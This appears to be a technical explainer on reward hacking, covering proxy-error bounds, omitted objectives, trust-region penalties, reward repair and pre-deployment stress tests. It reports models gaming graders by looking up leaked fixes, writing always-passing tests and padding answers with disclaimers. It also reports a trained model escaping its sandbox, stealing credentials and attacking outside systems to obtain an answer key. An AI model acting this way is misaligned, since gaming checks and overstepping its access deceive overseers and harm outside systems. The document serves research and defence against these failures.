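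The loss doesn't accumulate over a sequence of changes. If agents change one at a time, and each change raises the expected proxy total, the last policy has a higher expected proxy total than the first. The limit on the loss comes from comparing only those two policies, so it is the same after any number of changes. This requires each agent's expected reward to change by the same amount as the expected proxy total over the whole task. The team reward and a difference reward that clamps the full effect set both meet this condition.

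If several agents change together, the proxy total may fall, as it did when both rovers transmitted on the same radio channel. Any fall adds to the possible loss. An approximate reward can also let the proxy total fall. If its errors allow a drop of up to ε at each change, m changes can raise the original limit on the loss by as much as mε.

The bound is useless when it is at least as large as the greatest possible loss. If G lies between 0 and 1 at each step, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound tells us nothing once k reaches 0.5. For the two rovers, who make a single decision, the error ranges from 0 to 10. Subtracting 5 from the proxy everywhere reduces k to 5 without changing any rankings, but the bound is still 10, the full value of the starting outcome, while the actual loss was 2.

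A single bad state can also make the bound useless, because k must cover the worst error in any state, even one that agents never reach. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. A designer who estimates k from ordinary behaviour will miss those states, and an agent optimising the proxy may seek them out.

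### What happens when the proxy omits something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the effects of unlimited optimisation. In its model, the principal cares about several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Improving one attribute uses up resources that the others need.

In their example, a website that recommends content has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true objective is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0. The table shows one possible path.

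| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the website's revenue and engagement had been neglected. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls, so an early trial of this design would have looked like a success.

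Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes the principal arbitrarily badly off. The conditions are roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. The theorem covers only the eventual outcome, so a designer can't use it to work out how much optimisation is safe.

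*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine wrong proxies in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity, and one covered only part of the road network. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

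In one traffic simulation, the true objective included short journeys, which the proxy replaced with high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the stopped cars never arrived.

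Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the networks, by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. They saw related effects with longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even for the trained agents. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. But the sudden falls mean a designer can't rely on extrapolating from weaker agents.

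### Rewarding the means instead of the end

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding progress towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a slight error of this kind can lead to the worst possible result.

The example has three states, which one can picture as a rover waiting for a rare event. The rover waits an average of 50 days, spends one day on an exposed ridge for a reward of -1, and then observes the event for a reward of 20. The cycle takes 52 days on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 0.37 per day.

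Now suppose the proxy gives the rover 1 for each day on the ridge, because being there is a promising sign. Completing the cycle earns 21 on the proxy, or 0.40 per day. Staying on the ridge earns 1 per day, so the rover stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per day, the lowest average any policy can produce.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make this likely: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and some states that lead to them are easy to stay in but unrewarding in themselves. In their example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward was higher near the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung.

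Learning the reward from people's choices can cause this error. A person comparing two short clips tends to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A standard learning method assumes that the preferred clip contained more reward, so it assigns reward to the position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward can equal the long-run value of each state plus a constant when the clips are single steps and the data are unlimited.

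Potential-based shaping uses the same information more safely, because it pays the rover for reaching the ridge but not for staying there.

### Reward hacking in language-model training

In programming tasks, the proxy is usually a set of hidden tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how designers build these tasks from problems that people have already fixed. They copy the project, restore it to its state before the fix, and run the tests on whatever the agent produces. If the copy still contains the project's later history, the agent can look up the fix instead of working it out.

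*Maco-RL* (2026) reports this behaviour in ordinary training and evaluation. Models retrieved fixes from a project's version history, copied finished code from a build folder, and recovered missing functions from a second copy of the source. The developers removed these leaks. They also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent could not affect its score by editing them.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model could earn full reward by writing its own test function that always passed. After the model learned this in training, it submitted a wrong solution with such a function in 49.8% of responses under one system prompt. Adding a regularisation method suppressed the behaviour and kept the accuracy gains without changing the task reward.

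The problem also occurs when leading commercial models are trained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that never mentioned one. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers.

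In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repairing them. This figure covers several kinds of defect, so the share that agents could exploit was probably smaller.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew were hackable, to find out what effect unrepaired environments might have. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks in those tests.

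The trained model seemed aligned when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. In the cybersecurity tests, another language model simulated the results of the trained model's actions, and the researchers had deliberately made the training mix unusually bad. The experiment is good evidence that heavy reward hacking can generalise to serious harm, but it doesn't show how much hacking is needed.

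### Staying near a trusted policy

One remedy is to keep agents close to behaviour the principal already finds acceptable. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a trusted policy and call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive in the situations the trusted policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the principal worse off than under the trusted policy.

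A learned reward can correlate with quality on familiar behaviour but not elsewhere. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature. Suppose the weights are equal and a language model writes two kinds of answer equally often. The better kind has a quality of 0.9 and a spurious score of 0.2, and the worse kind has 0.3 and 0.1. The reward ranks them correctly, at 0.55 and 0.2. But it gives 0.6 to a third kind, which the model almost never writes, with a quality of 0.2 and a spurious score of 1. Training on this reward can shift the model to the third kind, lowering average quality from 0.6 to 0.2.

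Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the per-step reward under the trusted policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the trusted one. It equals the average of a ratio, minus 1. The ratio is the frequency of a state-action pair under the new policy divided by its frequency under the trusted one, and the average is taken over the new policy's behaviour.

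If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement. Unlike the bounded-error argument, this result allows very large errors in situations that the trusted policy rarely reaches, because visiting them frequently makes χ² large.

In practice, the designer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the trusted policy. The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often each policy visits each situation instead, because a small change in actions can gradually lead to very different situations. The table gives the median true reward from their experiments, where higher is better.

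| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions (usual type) | χ² penalty on states and actions visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

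For the language model, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visits, so the last two columns differ only in the formula for distance. The new penalty prevented reward hacking in every task, but sometimes missed much of the possible benefit. In the pandemic task, an agent trained with it scored −11.17, while one trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The results also use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess.

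The guarantee becomes harder to use as a team grows. If agents act independently in a single decision, the team's value of 1 + χ² is the product of the agents' individual values. Suppose each rover visits site Y 10% of the time under the trusted policy. A lone rover can raise this to 40% before χ² reaches 1. If ten rovers all raise their rates equally, each can reach only about 18% before the team's χ² reaches 1. Penalties that keep each agent fairly close to its old behaviour may therefore still allow a large change in the team's behaviour.

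### Repairing the proxy from feedback

A designer can also correct the proxy as its errors are found. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work in the website example. At the start, resources spent on revenue or engagement add more to the true objective than the same resources spent on diversity or well-being, so a proxy based on revenue and engagement is appropriate. When all four attributes reach 5, this advantage disappears and the principal should stop or change the proxy. The agent must move slowly enough for the principal to react, and must not waste resources on changes that don't raise the proxy.

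They also consider an agent that holds every omitted attribute fixed. If the designer has valued the included attributes correctly, the agent's proxy gains then equal true gains. Holding the omitted attributes fixed would rule out any rover visit to Y that contaminated new soil. But the agent needs some way to avoid affecting things its designer forgot to mention.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the repair. Their method, PBRR, works in a loop:

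1. Train a policy on the current proxy.
2. Ask which outcomes people prefer, comparing this policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Learn a correction to add to the original proxy.
4. Train again on the corrected version.

The correction mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy scored too highly. It is meant to leave the proxy unchanged where its scores already matched people's choices.

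Suppose the principal prefers (X, X) to (Y, X), but the proxy gives (X, X) a score of 10 and (Y, X) a score of 13. Subtracting more than 3 for a visit to Y fixes the ranking, so a correction of 4 would fit this preference as well as the true value of 5. But if a visit to Y raised the proxy by 4.5 on another day, a correction of 4 would still reward the visit, although the visit would leave the principal 0.5 worse off. Further comparisons can narrow the range of possible corrections. The designer must then use the corrected proxy in both terms of the difference reward.

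In simulated traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks, PBRR matched or beat every alternative within the allowed number of comparisons, and its policies outperformed the reference policy. It also worked with a random reference policy, even though staying close to such a policy would be of little use. However, a computer generated the preferences from the true reward, and each result averaged only three training runs.

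Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the trained policy, once it stops changing, does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that preferences are perfectly consistent and based on how far each course of action falls short of the best one, and that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do. Few real projects could meet these conditions. Training for longer on the repaired reward gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the glucose task, performance eventually fell, so a repaired proxy can still have errors that appear only under stronger optimisation.

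### Accepting changes only after an independent check

Optimas kept a change only if the whole system's score rose, which guards against a bad local reward but not against a bad global score. A check can catch an error in the objective only if it uses information that the proxy lacks. For the rovers, someone would have to inspect the soil at site Y.

Suppose a fifth of proposed changes are harmful, and the check rejects 90% of those and 10% of the good ones. Of the changes that pass, 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%, are harmful, down from 20% before the check. But if agents can submit 20 variants of a harmful change, and the check's errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one variant passes. The designer should limit repeated attempts and keep the result of the check out of the reward. If the result affects the reward, agents learn to satisfy the check, which becomes part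 of the proxy.

Small losses can also build up. If the check allows each new version to be up to 1 point worse than the last, a hundred changes could result in a loss of 100 points. Comparing every version with the trusted original prevents this.

Reliable checks are hard to build. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. On a scale where chance is 50%, one detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Every detector in their main results scored below 60% on at least one task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an unreliable visual check could make training worse.

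Human reviewers make mistakes too. At Anthropic, some dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer. After Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One possible reason is that some models misbehave mainly when there is a grader to satisfy, as the model trained by Qi and colleagues did. A check should therefore include situations in which cheating is possible and would be rewarded.

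### A stress test before use

The following procedure combines these methods, starting with the cheapest.

1. List what the proxy omits. For each item, estimate the most damage one agent's change could do and compare it with the proxy gain from that change. Site Y fails this test, because it does 5 of damage for a gain of 3. Repeat the comparison for pairs of agents.

2. Solve a small version exactly. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) gives an example in which an agent on a grid ends up in a pit. When the pit was worth 5, the best policy under the written reward avoided it, so the agent just needed better training. When the pit was worth 20, the best policy was to enter the nearest one, and all ten trained agents did so. The behaviour looked the same, but only the second case called for a new reward.

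3. Read exactly what the reward function receives. Anthropic had accidentally exposed models' private reasoning to the reward in some environments. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught the problem, which affected 8% of environments. If 8% of samples show a fault, the chance that 100 of them all miss it is about 1 in 4,000. A fault in one sample per thousand would take about 3,000 samples to find with 95% confidence.

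4. Score bad outcomes on purpose. *HARVE* (2026) provides 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and one designed to exploit a reward model. Across eight reward models, the test revealed severe failures on particular kinds of exploit. The designer should look at each category separately, because an average can hide them.

5. Let agents attack the proxy in a sandbox. The exact difference reward is useful here because it helps agents find flaws quickly. Train agents of several sizes for longer than planned, and measure the true outcome separately as the proxy rises. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) applies a similar idea to 72 simulated social institutions, where the loopholes that models find show which rules need repair.

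6. Repair the part that failed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with too few restrictions. The omitted damage at site Y requires a change to the reward, while a leaked answer requires a change to the environment. Repeat the earlier tests after either repair.

7. Start with limited use. Keep agents near a trusted policy, save earlier versions to return to, and continue the independent checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests another possible warning sign, a sudden rise in how far a model follows its grader's preferences over its developers'. Researchers have yet to establish whether this signal can reliably detect reward hacking during training.
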